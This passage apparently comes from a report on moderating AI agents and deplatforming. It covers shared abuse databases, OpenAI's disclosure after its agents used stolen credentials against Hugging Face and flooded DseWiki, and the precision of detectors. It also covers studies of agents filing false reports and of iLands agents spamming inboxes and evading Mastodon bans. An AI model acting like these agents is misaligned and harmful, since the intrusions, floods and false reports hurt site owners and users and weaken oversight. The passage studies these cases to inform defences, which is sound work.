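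### Sharing signals between platforms

An abuse contact lets one site report a problem to one host. Platforms that face the same offenders have also built systems to warn each other.

The oldest of these are databases of file fingerprints, known as hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from an image or video. When a platform removes a file, it adds the hash to a shared database, and other platforms can check new uploads against it to find copies without exchanging the file. Companies use such databases for images of child sexual abuse, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a separate one for terrorist material.

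Lantern, which the industry association Tech Coalition launched in 2023, extends the idea from files to accounts. Participating companies share signals connected with child sexual exploitation, such as email addresses, usernames and links. A signal is only a lead, which each company has to investigate under its own rules. In the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared links that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. This suggests that a tip from one company can expose many violations on another's platform. But the figure doesn't show how many of these Meta would have found anyway or removed by mistake.

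In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek criticised this kind of cooperation for letting platforms make joint decisions that outsiders can't examine or challenge, so that one company's mistake can spread to the others. A fingerprint also carries no context. The same video may be propaganda when a supporter posts it and evidence when a human rights group does. The signals are kept secret because offenders could use a public list to work out what to change, but this also means that someone who loses an account may never learn that the suspicion started at another company.

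Lantern covers only child exploitation, so sites would need a separate scheme for AI agents. Fingerprints of whole messages would probably work badly, because an agent can easily reword a message. Usernames would help only a little, since the agents on DseWiki often changed theirs. Stolen credentials and outside storage accounts look more promising, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had these in common. Companies could compare fingerprints of long, random credentials without revealing them.

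Such a scheme would have saved little time in July unless OpenAI had also searched its systems sooner. OpenAI didn't find the stolen credentials until 20 July, and a database can't match what a member hasn't submitted. The greater benefit would come from including model providers as members, since they could search their own records for a phrase or link that a small site reports. But innocent people also repeat such phrases, as journalists did when they quoted the wiki agents. A match should therefore lead the provider to investigate, and any ban should depend on what it finds.

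### What operators disclose, and when

If an operator discovers that its own agents caused the damage, it can spare others the work of tracing them by saying so. In its first public statement on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the source. Executives at other AI companies demanded more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would continue to notify service owners directly. It published the full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement.

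OpenAI also let in three outside researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research (METR, 2026). They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. They looked mainly at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of how the company detected and traced the agents rests largely on OpenAI's report. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such reviewers depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

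OpenAI handled the wiki episode very differently. It confirmed the episode only after Reuters and the Nightingale researchers made it public on 4 September. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not contacted him. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

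OpenAI replied that the industry had no standard for disclosing misalignment incidents. It wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that it was "past time for us to define standards". Thomas Larsen, one of the Nightingale researchers, thought the company should have reported the episode immediately.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* partly disputes the claim that there was no standard. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has signed the accompanying code of practice, which gives providers five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nolan gives a two-day limit for the most severe incidents.

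But a dormant wiki full of unwanted pages doesn't fit these categories well, as The Next Web concedes. OpenAI did report it to the European Commission, but even a prompt report might not have helped DseWiki's moderator, because such reports go to the authorities, not the public.

American law offers less. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but it defines those incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, wants legislators to extend the existing laws to cover such cases instead of relying on voluntary disclosure.

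OpenAI published its voluntary framework on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review, and an employee who is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The company then puts the case on one of three tracks. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations will take longer. Security and legal obligations can delay the details on any track.

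OpenAI disclosed six further incidents the same day. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. Some of the behaviour therefore seems to have gone unnoticed for months, and a disclosure deadline does not shorten that delay.

The slowest track will generally be for complex cases that involve third parties. The wiki episode would probably have been on that track, so the people who most needed a warning could have waited longest for the full report. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends. The most useful notice for a site owner would list the names, phrases and addresses to search for, even if OpenAI could not yet explain why its agents had used them.

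## Deciding when the evidence is enough: false alarms, appeals and abused reports

A site owner who finds a familiar phrase in the logs does not yet know whether a misbehaving agent wrote it. Blocking the account may lock out an innocent person, but waiting may let the damage continue. On a small wiki, someone can look at each account before deciding, but a platform with a million accounts has to rely on detection software. Even accurate software can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones.

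### How an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

A false positive is an innocent account that the detector flags, and a false negative is a misbehaving agent that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are misbehaving.

Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are misbehaving agents. The detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts.

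| | Misbehaving agents | Other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |

Of the 18,900 flagged accounts, 9,000 are agents, so precision is about 48%. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of innocent accounts, but there are 99 innocent accounts for every agent, so that 1% amounts to 9,900 wrong flags. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% would reduce wrong flags to 990 and raise precision to about 90%. Catching 99% of the agents instead of 90%, with the error rate still at 1%, would raise precision only to 50%.

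The result also depends heavily on how common the agents are. If there were only 1,000, the original detector's precision would be about 8%. In a test sample with equal numbers of agents and innocent accounts, its precision would be 99%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99% figure and badly mislead a platform that relied on it.

How much precision a platform needs depends on how the harm a wrongful ban causes compares with the harm a correct ban prevents. With 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, banning every flagged account does more good than harm only if a correct ban prevents more than 1.1 times the harm a wrongful ban causes. With 990 wrong flags, the threshold falls to 0.11. Banning an agent that empties bank accounts easily passes the first threshold, but banning one that posts clumsy but harmless comments probably doesn't.

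### Wrongful bans on large platforms

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI more to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. Some months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a petition for human review of appeals and an explanation of the bans has since gathered more than 60,000 signatures. The number of signatures doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, since people can sign without having lost an account.

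Individual cases show how much a ban can harm account holders. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. If the hackers posted such material, the detector may have flagged the account correctly, but the ban still punished the wrong person.

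Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. Even if the 13% figure is accurate, wrongful bans could still increase. If human staff get 100 of every 10,000 decisions wrong, the new tools would get 87 wrong, but they would get 174 wrong if they made twice as many decisions. The 13% figure also doesn't separate wrongful removals from missed violations.

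Several unnamed Meta employees raised a similar concern with the Guardian in November. One said that automated systems can make mistakes at a greater scale because they work faster than people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). The employees also said that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English. Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026) reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems that autumn for restrictions on the American protest coalition No Kings, a Senate candidate in Florida and the campaign of Brazil's president.

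Ordinary software faults add to the detector's own errors. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bug may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans from May 2026. Testing the detector on sample accounts might not reveal such a bug.

### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Tumblr users filed about 8,300 appeals in the second half of 2025. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of them, rejected 48% and classed the rest as duplicates. Users in the European Union can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms, and received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. It overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of the first 1,500 or so disputes it decided, according to its *Transparency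 Report* (2025).

These figures are shares of contested cases, so they can't be compared directly with TikTok's lower figure. TikTok reinstated nearly one in twenty of all the videos it removed, contested or not. Suppose a platform bans 100,000 accounts, 2,000 owners appeal, and it reverses 900 of the bans. The reversal rate is 45%. If all the other bans were correct, the error rate is 0.9%. If another 9,100 innocent owners didn't appeal, the error rate is 10%, but the reversal rate is still 45%.

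The appeal decision can also be wrong. In most disputes about suspended accounts, platforms don't supply the content needed for an independent review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). A reversal in such a case may reflect missing evidence even if the user broke the rules. A rejection is not reliable evidence of guilt either. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) describes Jasmine Ault of Toronto, whose appeal to Meta ended within minutes. She never learned which rule her Facebook account had supposedly broken.

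Some reversals concern harm that a platform missed. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). People again chose which cases to bring, so to estimate its error rate, a platform would have to re-examine a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody contested.

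### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

A wrongful ban on an agent can hurt someone who has never used the site. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a trip by a day. The agent cancels the hotel, and then the airline's website bans it before it can change the flight. The traveller has a flight on the old date and nowhere to sleep. If the ban had come ten minutes earlier, while the agent was comparing prices, the traveller would have lost only some time. The airline can't tell these situations apart because it can't see the hotel booking.

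Restarting the agent may not solve the problem, because if it has lost track of which steps it completed, it may pay for something twice. When the evidence is uncertain, a site should therefore prefer a response it can undo, unless the possible harm is severe.

A temporary step does less harm if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose an hour's suspension harms an innocent user a tenth as much as a ban. With the less precise detector, suspending every flagged account is justified if the benefit of stopping an agent for that hour is at least as large as the harm of 0.11 wrongful bans. The threshold for banning them all is 1.1. A reviewer can also use the hour to examine the account properly.

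Slowing an agent down works well against floods of posts. DseWiki had gained about 100 pages a year before OpenAI's agents began adding about 400 a day. A limit on each account would have done little, because the agents used thousands of names, but a limit of 20 new pages a day for the whole site would have blocked most of the flood. However, agents could use up that allowance before any human added a page.

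Removing an agent's write access stops it from posting or editing but still lets it read. This works well for a wiki or a code repository, but it doesn't help if the agent is copying private data. Suspension is safer when a single action, such as sending money, could do lasting damage. It isn't fully reversible, though, because a deadline may pass while the account is suspended. An immediate ban makes sense when the evidence is strong and the harm is serious, for example when an agent is using stolen credentials.

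Such steps, arranged in order of severity, form a system of graduated sanctions, like Facebook's strikes. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts graduated sanctions to agents that remember nothing between sessions. Each penalty restricts what the agent can do, whether or not the agent knows about it. New agents' contributions go into a queue for closer scrutiny, and agents gain further rights as they build up a record.

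Johnson also proposes treating broken agents differently from hostile ones. An agent that posts the same comment 500 times because of a fault needs a pause and a message to its operator, who will probably want to fix it. The same message would only alert a spammer that they had been detected. Johnson simulated other parts of the scheme with 100 agents, but the simulation never triggered the sanctions. Whether they would work, and how often a hostile agent could pass as a broken one, is still unknown.

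### False reports as a weapon

Many investigations begin with a report from a user, and agents can file reports too. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes three simulations in which AI agents could report each other for breaking written rules. In one, agents marketed products on a social network and competed for the votes of simulated users. In another, chatbot services competed to give the better answer to the same request. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose stock could collapse. An agent that lost its place earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

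Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They made others with prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit one to use reports against competitors.

At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to abuse reports. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report another agent because their products competed.

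In the fishing simulation, the fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, since a fishing company has a particular reason to report competitors that overfish, whereas a marketer gains from the removal of any competitor. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports removed most of the fishing companies within three rounds.

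Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports across 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. The scores below measure how well each method removed bad agents while sparing good ones. Random removal would score 1.

| Method | What happens after a report | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The platform removes the reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small AI model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
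| Backfire | The model checks the report, and the platform removes the reporter if it is false | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Reports from reliable reporters count for more | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | Reliability counts, and each further false report costs the reporter more | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Backfire did best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports, but it did worse than random removal in the chatbot simulation with fine-tuned agents. It punishes an honest mistake as severely as a deliberate lie, and the model that checks the reports also makes mistakes.

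RepVote gives each reporter a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), where v is the number of reports the check confirmed and f is the number it rejected. A new reporter starts at two-thirds. An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. After four of each, its reputation is still 0.55. EscRepVote counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on. If k is 3, four false reports count as 30, and the same agent's reputation falls to 0.16.

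Under EscRepVote, a false report makes the filing agent's later reports count for less but never removes the agent, so an occasional honest mistake does little harm. The method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, which makes it a sensible choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

If only 1% of a real platform's accounts were bad, honest mistakes could make up a much larger share of the false reports than in these simulations. The simulations also didn't let agents open new accounts. On an open platform, an agent with a ruined reputation might do so and start again with a reputation of two-thirds.

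### Agents that write to the complaints desk

Even without false reports, agents can overwhelm the people who handle complaints. iLands is a platform where people create AI agents that try to earn money online. Smith (2026) reproduces founder Kaixin Tang's explanation of why the agents need money. Each agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, a unit worth about a tenth of a cent of computing, and uses about 230 a day on average. An agent that earned nothing would run out in roughly two to six weeks and enter a recoverable state called Deep Rest.

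In September 2026, many of these agents emailed strangers to look for work. Ernie Smith received more than a dozen of these emails in three days, mostly offering research for around $25 (Tedium, *The Worst Spam Emails*, 2026). *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 in a week. Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found no platform instruction or human orchestration behind the emails.

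If Tang is right, 40 agents may each have chosen Sebo separately, so a limit on how many emails one agent can send would not have helped him much. The limit would have to count all the messages one person receives from all agents. Tang said iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was still reviewing ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту*, links iLands to trouble on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. He writes that after administrators blocked automated sign-ups, agents sent them personal pleas to be let in, and that one bot tried to register 19 times. He gives no source for either claim.

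Administrators' own posts support part of this account. On 7 September, jaz (2026), an administrator of the Welsh server toot.wales, described an AI agent that had appealed its suspension and also emailed the server's help line. It argued that it had done nothing the server's policy prohibited. The post doesn't mention iLands, and neither the agent's connection with iLands nor the 19 attempts have been confirmed. Szell (2026) reported that attempted sign-ups on another server had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks, which he attributed to AI bots.

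Toot.wales then announced that it would charge agents $100 for an account and $10 per email. Another server's administrator, stux (2026), introduced similar charges because agents had ignored an outright ban. A second post by jaz (2026) shows a reply to Toot.wales from an agent called Arkady, which apologised for registering before it had read the policy. It could neither pay nor name a human owner, so it asked for its account to be deleted. Arkady's reply suggests that some agents will follow a rule once they read it, although Toot.wales's administrator still had to deal with another email.

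Appeals from agents could also crowd out those from wrongly banned people. Suppose the platform with a million accounts bans every account that the more precise detector flags. If all 9,000 agents appeal, along with half of the 990 innocent owners, only about one appeal in 19 comes from an innocent person. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,600 hours. As detectors improve, it becomes more tempting to ignore appeals, which makes it harder for a wrongly banned person to get a hearing.

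Letting AI review the appeals would save time but might repeat the original mistake. Johnson points out that agents running on the same model don't make independent judgments. That would also be a problem if one model both banned an account and reviewed the ban. Attackers can also exploit automated support. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

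An Irish appeals body, the Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, has tried a simpler remedy. It now accepts appeals only by post or through an online form with a word limit, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). Officials had worried that they might miss the real argument in long AI-written submissions. The office has no evidence of fully automated appeals, and its €50 fee may discourage them. But a fee can also discourage someone who has just lost their income along with their account. Some officials also feared that requiring the form would make appeals less accessible.

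A platform could require an agent's operator to submit the appeal. An operator with 88 banned agents could then send one appeal instead of 88, and an operator who didn't care about the bans would probably send none.

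## What banning accounts and forums has achieved

Even a correct ban achieves little if the harm continues somewhere else. Researchers therefore have to find out both whether harm fell where the ban happened and whether it moved elsewhere. The evidence on the first question is much better, because researchers can often get a platform's posts from before and after a ban, while a banned person may move to any of a dozen other sites under a different name.

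### Reddit's forum bans of 2015 and 2020

Reddit hosts a very large number of topic-based forums run by volunteers. In the summer of 2015, the company closed r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers and existed to ridicule overweight people, and a smaller racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed about 25,600 people who had posted at least five times in one of the two. They matched each person with a similar user of other forums to separate the effect of the ban from changes across Reddit.

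About 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit after the ban, compared with 10% of the matched users. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Before the ban, the people who stayed had used many more hateful words than the matched users. Afterwards, this difference shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. Many of those who stayed became more active in other Reddit forums, but hateful language did not rise significantly there. Some users set up replacements with names such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

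The ban therefore worked for Reddit, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues doubted that it had made the internet as a whole less hateful. They found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a similar site where successors to both forums continued much as before.

The falls of 81% and 91% probably also exaggerate how much people changed. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) points out that the 2015 analysis included posts in the banned forums themselves. Someone who had used slurs only in r/fatpeoplehate would show a 100% fall once it closed, even if their posts elsewhere stayed the same.

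Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem in their study of a later ban. On 29 June 2020, Reddit prohibited hateful content and immediately closed about 2,000 forums. It left their users' accounts open, so a member of a closed forum could post in any other forum the same day. This makes the case a good test of closing forums, but it doesn't show the effect of banning people.

The study used about 1.8 billion comments from 2020. Reddit never published the full list of closed forums, so Di Lizia and Shevchenko reconstructed a list of the 112 largest. They identified about 189,000 people who had commented in at least one of these between January and March, and compared them with users who had not. If slurs fell by 25% among the affected users and by 5% among the others, the estimated effect of the ban would be the difference, 20 percentage points. This method assumes that both groups would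 have changed in the same way without the ban. The study excluded all comments in the banned forums.

After the bans, the people who had spent the largest share of their time in the banned forums commented more on the rest of Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko give the increase as 10% in their introduction but about 5% in their detailed results. The increase came from users of left-wing forums, whose comments rose by about 15%, while the most committed users of right-wing forums showed no change.

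The number of slurs per comment fell by about 20% among affected users. Most of this fall remained when Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared people writing in the same discussion, so users moving to politer forums can't explain most of it. Stricter moderation can't either, since it would have affected everyone in the discussion. The fall took about ten weeks to level off. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think the most likely explanation is that people had picked up habits of speech in the banned forums and gradually lost them.

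They also looked for recreated forums by measuring how often former members replied to each other elsewhere on Reddit. These replies rose sharply in the week after the ban, when many people were presumably discussing it, and then returned to their earlier trend. A large successor forum would have kept them high, but a revival by a few hundred people might not show up in an average over so many users.

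The study measured hate speech with a dictionary of known slurs, which misses coded insults and hateful statements in polite language. It also covers only Reddit. Members of one closed forum, r/gendercritical, tried to rebuild it on a separate website, which shut down in 2025. Other groups may have moved their worst conversations to private channels while behaving better on Reddit, although the increase in their comments makes it unlikely that they left Reddit entirely.

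### Where banned people and forums went

In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues studied people on Gab, a social network with very little moderation, whose Twitter or Reddit accounts had been suspended. Of the 1,961 Twitter users in the comparison, 59% opened their Gab account after their last Twitter post. Of the 5,216 Reddit users, 76% opened theirs after their last Reddit post.

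This figure is the share of suspended users found on Gab who joined after their suspension, not the share of all suspended users who moved there. Ali and colleagues started with a collection of Gab posts and looked for suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts with the same names, so everyone in the sample was already on Gab. Suppose Twitter suspended 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 had Gab accounts at some point and 1,180 opened them after the suspension. The study's figure would be 59%, but only 1.2% of the suspended people would have moved to Gab. The sample also leaves out anyone who changed their username.

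To measure a general rate of displacement, researchers would have to start with everyone who was banned and find out where each person went. Occasionally they can get close to this because the destination is obvious. *No Easy Way Out* (2023), for example, cites a finding that roughly half of the QAnon conspiracy theorists on Voat moved to a site called Poal when Voat shut down.

In the Gab study, the people who did move posted more often each day than before, but their average number of followers fell from 7,764 on Twitter to 167 on Gab, a loss of 98%. Part of this loss reflects the age of the accounts, since the Twitter accounts averaged more than 51,000 posts and the Gab accounts fewer than 500. Former Reddit users became more toxic on Gab, according to software that scores how rude or aggressive a post is. About 60% of former Twitter users became slightly less toxic, while 20% became much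 more toxic.

A smaller audience may also be more dangerous. Jeremy Blackburn, one of the researchers, argues in Binghamton University's *Study shows users banned from social platforms go elsewhere with increased toxicity* that the followers who move with a banned person are probably the most committed. He considers it an open question whether it's worse for many people to see something bad or for a few to see something more extreme.

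Whole forums can move too. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blame women or their own looks for their lack of relationships. Using more than six million posts, it compared the last 120 days on Reddit with the first 120 days on the new sites. Daily posts fell by 55% for r/The_Donald and by 73% for r/Incels. Fewer newcomers also arrived, presumably because nobody could stumble on the forums while browsing Reddit.

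Those who remained posted more per person, but the people who moved had been unusually active on Reddit to begin with, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the ban made them angrier. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed 8,651 r/The_Donald users who kept their names and found that they typically posted about 43% less after the move. The most active 25% posted only about a quarter as much as before. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since people who post a great deal in one four-month period tend to post less in the next.

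The tone worsened on the new r/The_Donald site, where the share of toxic posts among those that mentioned the group's favourite targets, such as Democrats, rose by 42% at first and then slowly declined. There was no significant change for r/Incels. Even if the 42% increase had applied to all posts on the new r/The_Donald site, there would still have been about a third fewer toxic posts than before, because the total number of posts had fallen so much. However, these figures cover only one new site for each forum, and some members certainly went elsewhere. Former r/Incels members, for example, reportedly gathered in another Reddit forum until Reddit closed that one too.

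Other groups have held together better. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) traced users from Reddit to Voat and found that a few very active members drove the growth of the new GreatAwakening conspiracy-theory forum. Most of the active r/fatpeoplehate users, by contrast, became less active on Voat. Perhaps people work harder to rebuild a group that they believe is fighting for something important.

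When the social network Parler went offline in January 2021 after losing its hosting, its users moved nearly all their activity to other fringe networks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* measured what people viewed as well as what they posted. It found that Parler's users spent more time on other fringe networks while it was offline, and that their total activity on such networks did not fall significantly. They had already chosen a fringe network over Twitter and Facebook, so switching to another may have been a small step. The exceptional political unrest at the time may also have affected the result.

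Well-known individuals seem to do worse after a ban. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing influencers who had already been banned with those banned later. Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and views of their Wikipedia page 43% lower. Temporary bans also reduced attention. Because people may search for an influencer wherever that person posts, these figures partly capture activity on other platforms, which most studies miss. But they measure curiosity, so they can miss a small group of devoted followers who already know where to find the influencer and don't need to search.

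### Removing organised networks all at once

Unlike forum bans, which scatter a group's members, some removals target its leaders. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They followed 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the removed members' posts. Because the removals happened on different dates, they could use people whose organisation Facebook had not yet removed as the comparison group.

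On average, the audience had been seeing 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day, and the removals cut this by nearly half a piece, or roughly 10%. Exposure still fell when Thomas and Wahedi left out posts by the removed members, so deleting those posts doesn't explain the whole drop. People also interacted less with others in the same audience. The organisation's closest followers saw and posted more hateful content at first, but within two months they too were below their earlier level. Data from only the first few weeks might therefore have suggested that the removals backfired with this group.

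Thomas and Wahedi argue that removing everyone at once matters because it leaves no accounts to guide returning members back to each other. This is plausible, but they had no gradual removals to compare with. Both worked at Meta, and outsiders cannot check the individual-level data. The study covers only Facebook, so it doesn't measure how active the removed leaders were on other platforms.

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter carried out a much larger removal, banning Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. McCabe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that less misinformation circulated on Twitter afterwards. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, the study concluded that platforms may be able to control the spread of misinformation in part. People who had followed the banned accounts also tended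 to share less misinformation, according to the summary in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025). But the ban coincided with so many other events, including the attack itself, that its effect is difficult to isolate.

A longer study found less encouraging results. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022 and grouped the accounts by who shared whose posts. The group that included Trump's account produced a much smaller share of tweets about vaccines after the ban, but from March 2021 two neighbouring right-wing groups produced a larger share than expected from earlier trends. All three groups also linked to less reliable websites.

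Broniatowski and colleagues do not claim that the ban caused these changes. Covid vaccines were reaching the public at the time, and in March 2021 Twitter introduced a separate strike system for medical misinformation. A group's share of vaccine tweets can also grow because other users lose interest in the subject. Still, the results suggest how a ban could reduce misinformation among the followers of banned accounts while similar accounts took over some of the audience. A researcher who looked only at the targeted group would miss such displacement within a single platform.

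Buntain and Snegovaya followed 1,778 Twitter accounts whose owners had answered a survey before the ban. Judging by the news sites they linked to, these people became more politically extreme immediately afterwards, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. Similar users on Reddit showed no such pattern. As on Facebook, the first few weeks on Twitter were a poor guide to the longer-term result. By April 2022, however, about a quarter of the Twitter accounts had disappeared or gone quiet, and conservatives were more likely to be among them, which may explain some of the drift.

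### Whether bans would work the same way on AI agents

These studies are about people, so applying them to AI agents requires inference. They suggest four reasons bans can work: people lose their audience, they lose a place to meet, the norms around them change, and starting again takes effort. Each reason may or may not apply to an agent.

Losing an audience should hurt any agent that needs one. If an agent's propaganda or marketing account is banned, its followers have to find the replacement and decide to trust it, whether a person or a machine writes the posts. A fall from 7,764 followers to 167 would hurt such an agent as much as it would a human propagandist. But many harmful agents have no followers to lose. The iLands agents that emailed strangers in search of work needed only a list of addresses, and an agent that steals data is better off without an audience.

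Losing a meeting place will probably matter less to agents than to people. When a human forum moves, someone has to announce the new address, and members who miss the announcement or don't make the effort drop out. OpenAI's agents used DseWiki as a meeting place of sorts. Copies of an agent share a model and often the same instructions, so they may well settle on the same new site without an announcement. After OpenAI deleted its agents' internal message board, new runs reportedly built a substitute within days. Substitutes also appeared on Reddit in 2015, and they failed partly because Reddit kept closing them. A site that removes an agents' meeting place should expect to have to keep closing substitutes too.

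The effect on norms could in some cases be stronger in agents than in people. What a model reads during a task influences what it writes, so an agent that picks up abusive language or bad instructions from a forum might improve as soon as it stops reading that forum, whereas people on Reddit took about ten weeks. On Moltbook, removing posts that contained malicious instructions would have protected every agent that had not yet read them. But an agent may already have saved the material in its memory files, and an agent whose operator told it to be abusive will continue regardless of what it reads.

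The comparison with people is weakest when it comes to the effort of starting again. Much of the fall in activity after r/The_Donald and r/Incels moved came from casual members who never followed. An operator's fleet has no casual members, so if one person runs 88 agents and points them at a new site, all 88 will go. The operator may have to help them open accounts, as Ash's did, but doesn't have to persuade them to move.

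A group of agents with many different owners would behave more like a human forum, because each owner would have to decide whether to follow the group to a new site. Some would lose interest, and others might never learn where the group had gone. So if a forum such as Moltbook closed, its agents might scatter much as Reddit's users did. Closing the same number of accounts under one owner would achieve far less unless the owner gave up.

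Removing all of an operator's accounts at the same time still seems sensible. It would cut off the people those accounts had been reaching, as it did when Facebook removed hate organisations. It would disrupt the agents themselves only if they coordinated through the platform. Agents that get their instructions from the operator's own machine would not need to find one another again.

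## Who comes back after a ban and how returners are recognised

Some people move to another site after a ban, but others come back. They may wait for a temporary block to expire or open a new account. Wikipedia is a good place to study both kinds of return because its records of edits, blocks and appeals are public and go back many years.

### After a temporary block

*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors of the English Wikipedia after their first temporary block. Moderators had blocked them for personal attacks, harassment, edit wars or other disruptive editing. The study left out accounts active for less than a month or with fewer than eight comments, since people often open such accounts just to cause trouble. The median block lasted one day.

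Moderators blocked 15.4% of these editors again within a week and 38.5% within six months. Over the same six months, 30% stopped taking part in Wikipedia's discussions, a third of them during the block. The two groups can overlap, because an editor can reoffend and then leave. Moderators never blocked 47.7% a second time, but some of these editors had left and so had little chance to reoffend.

The paper's introduction gives a six-month reoffending rate of only 18%, apparently for the same editors. The higher figure fits the other results better, because about 52% of the editors eventually received another block, half of them within 32 days. That means roughly 26% of all the editors reoffended within 32 days.

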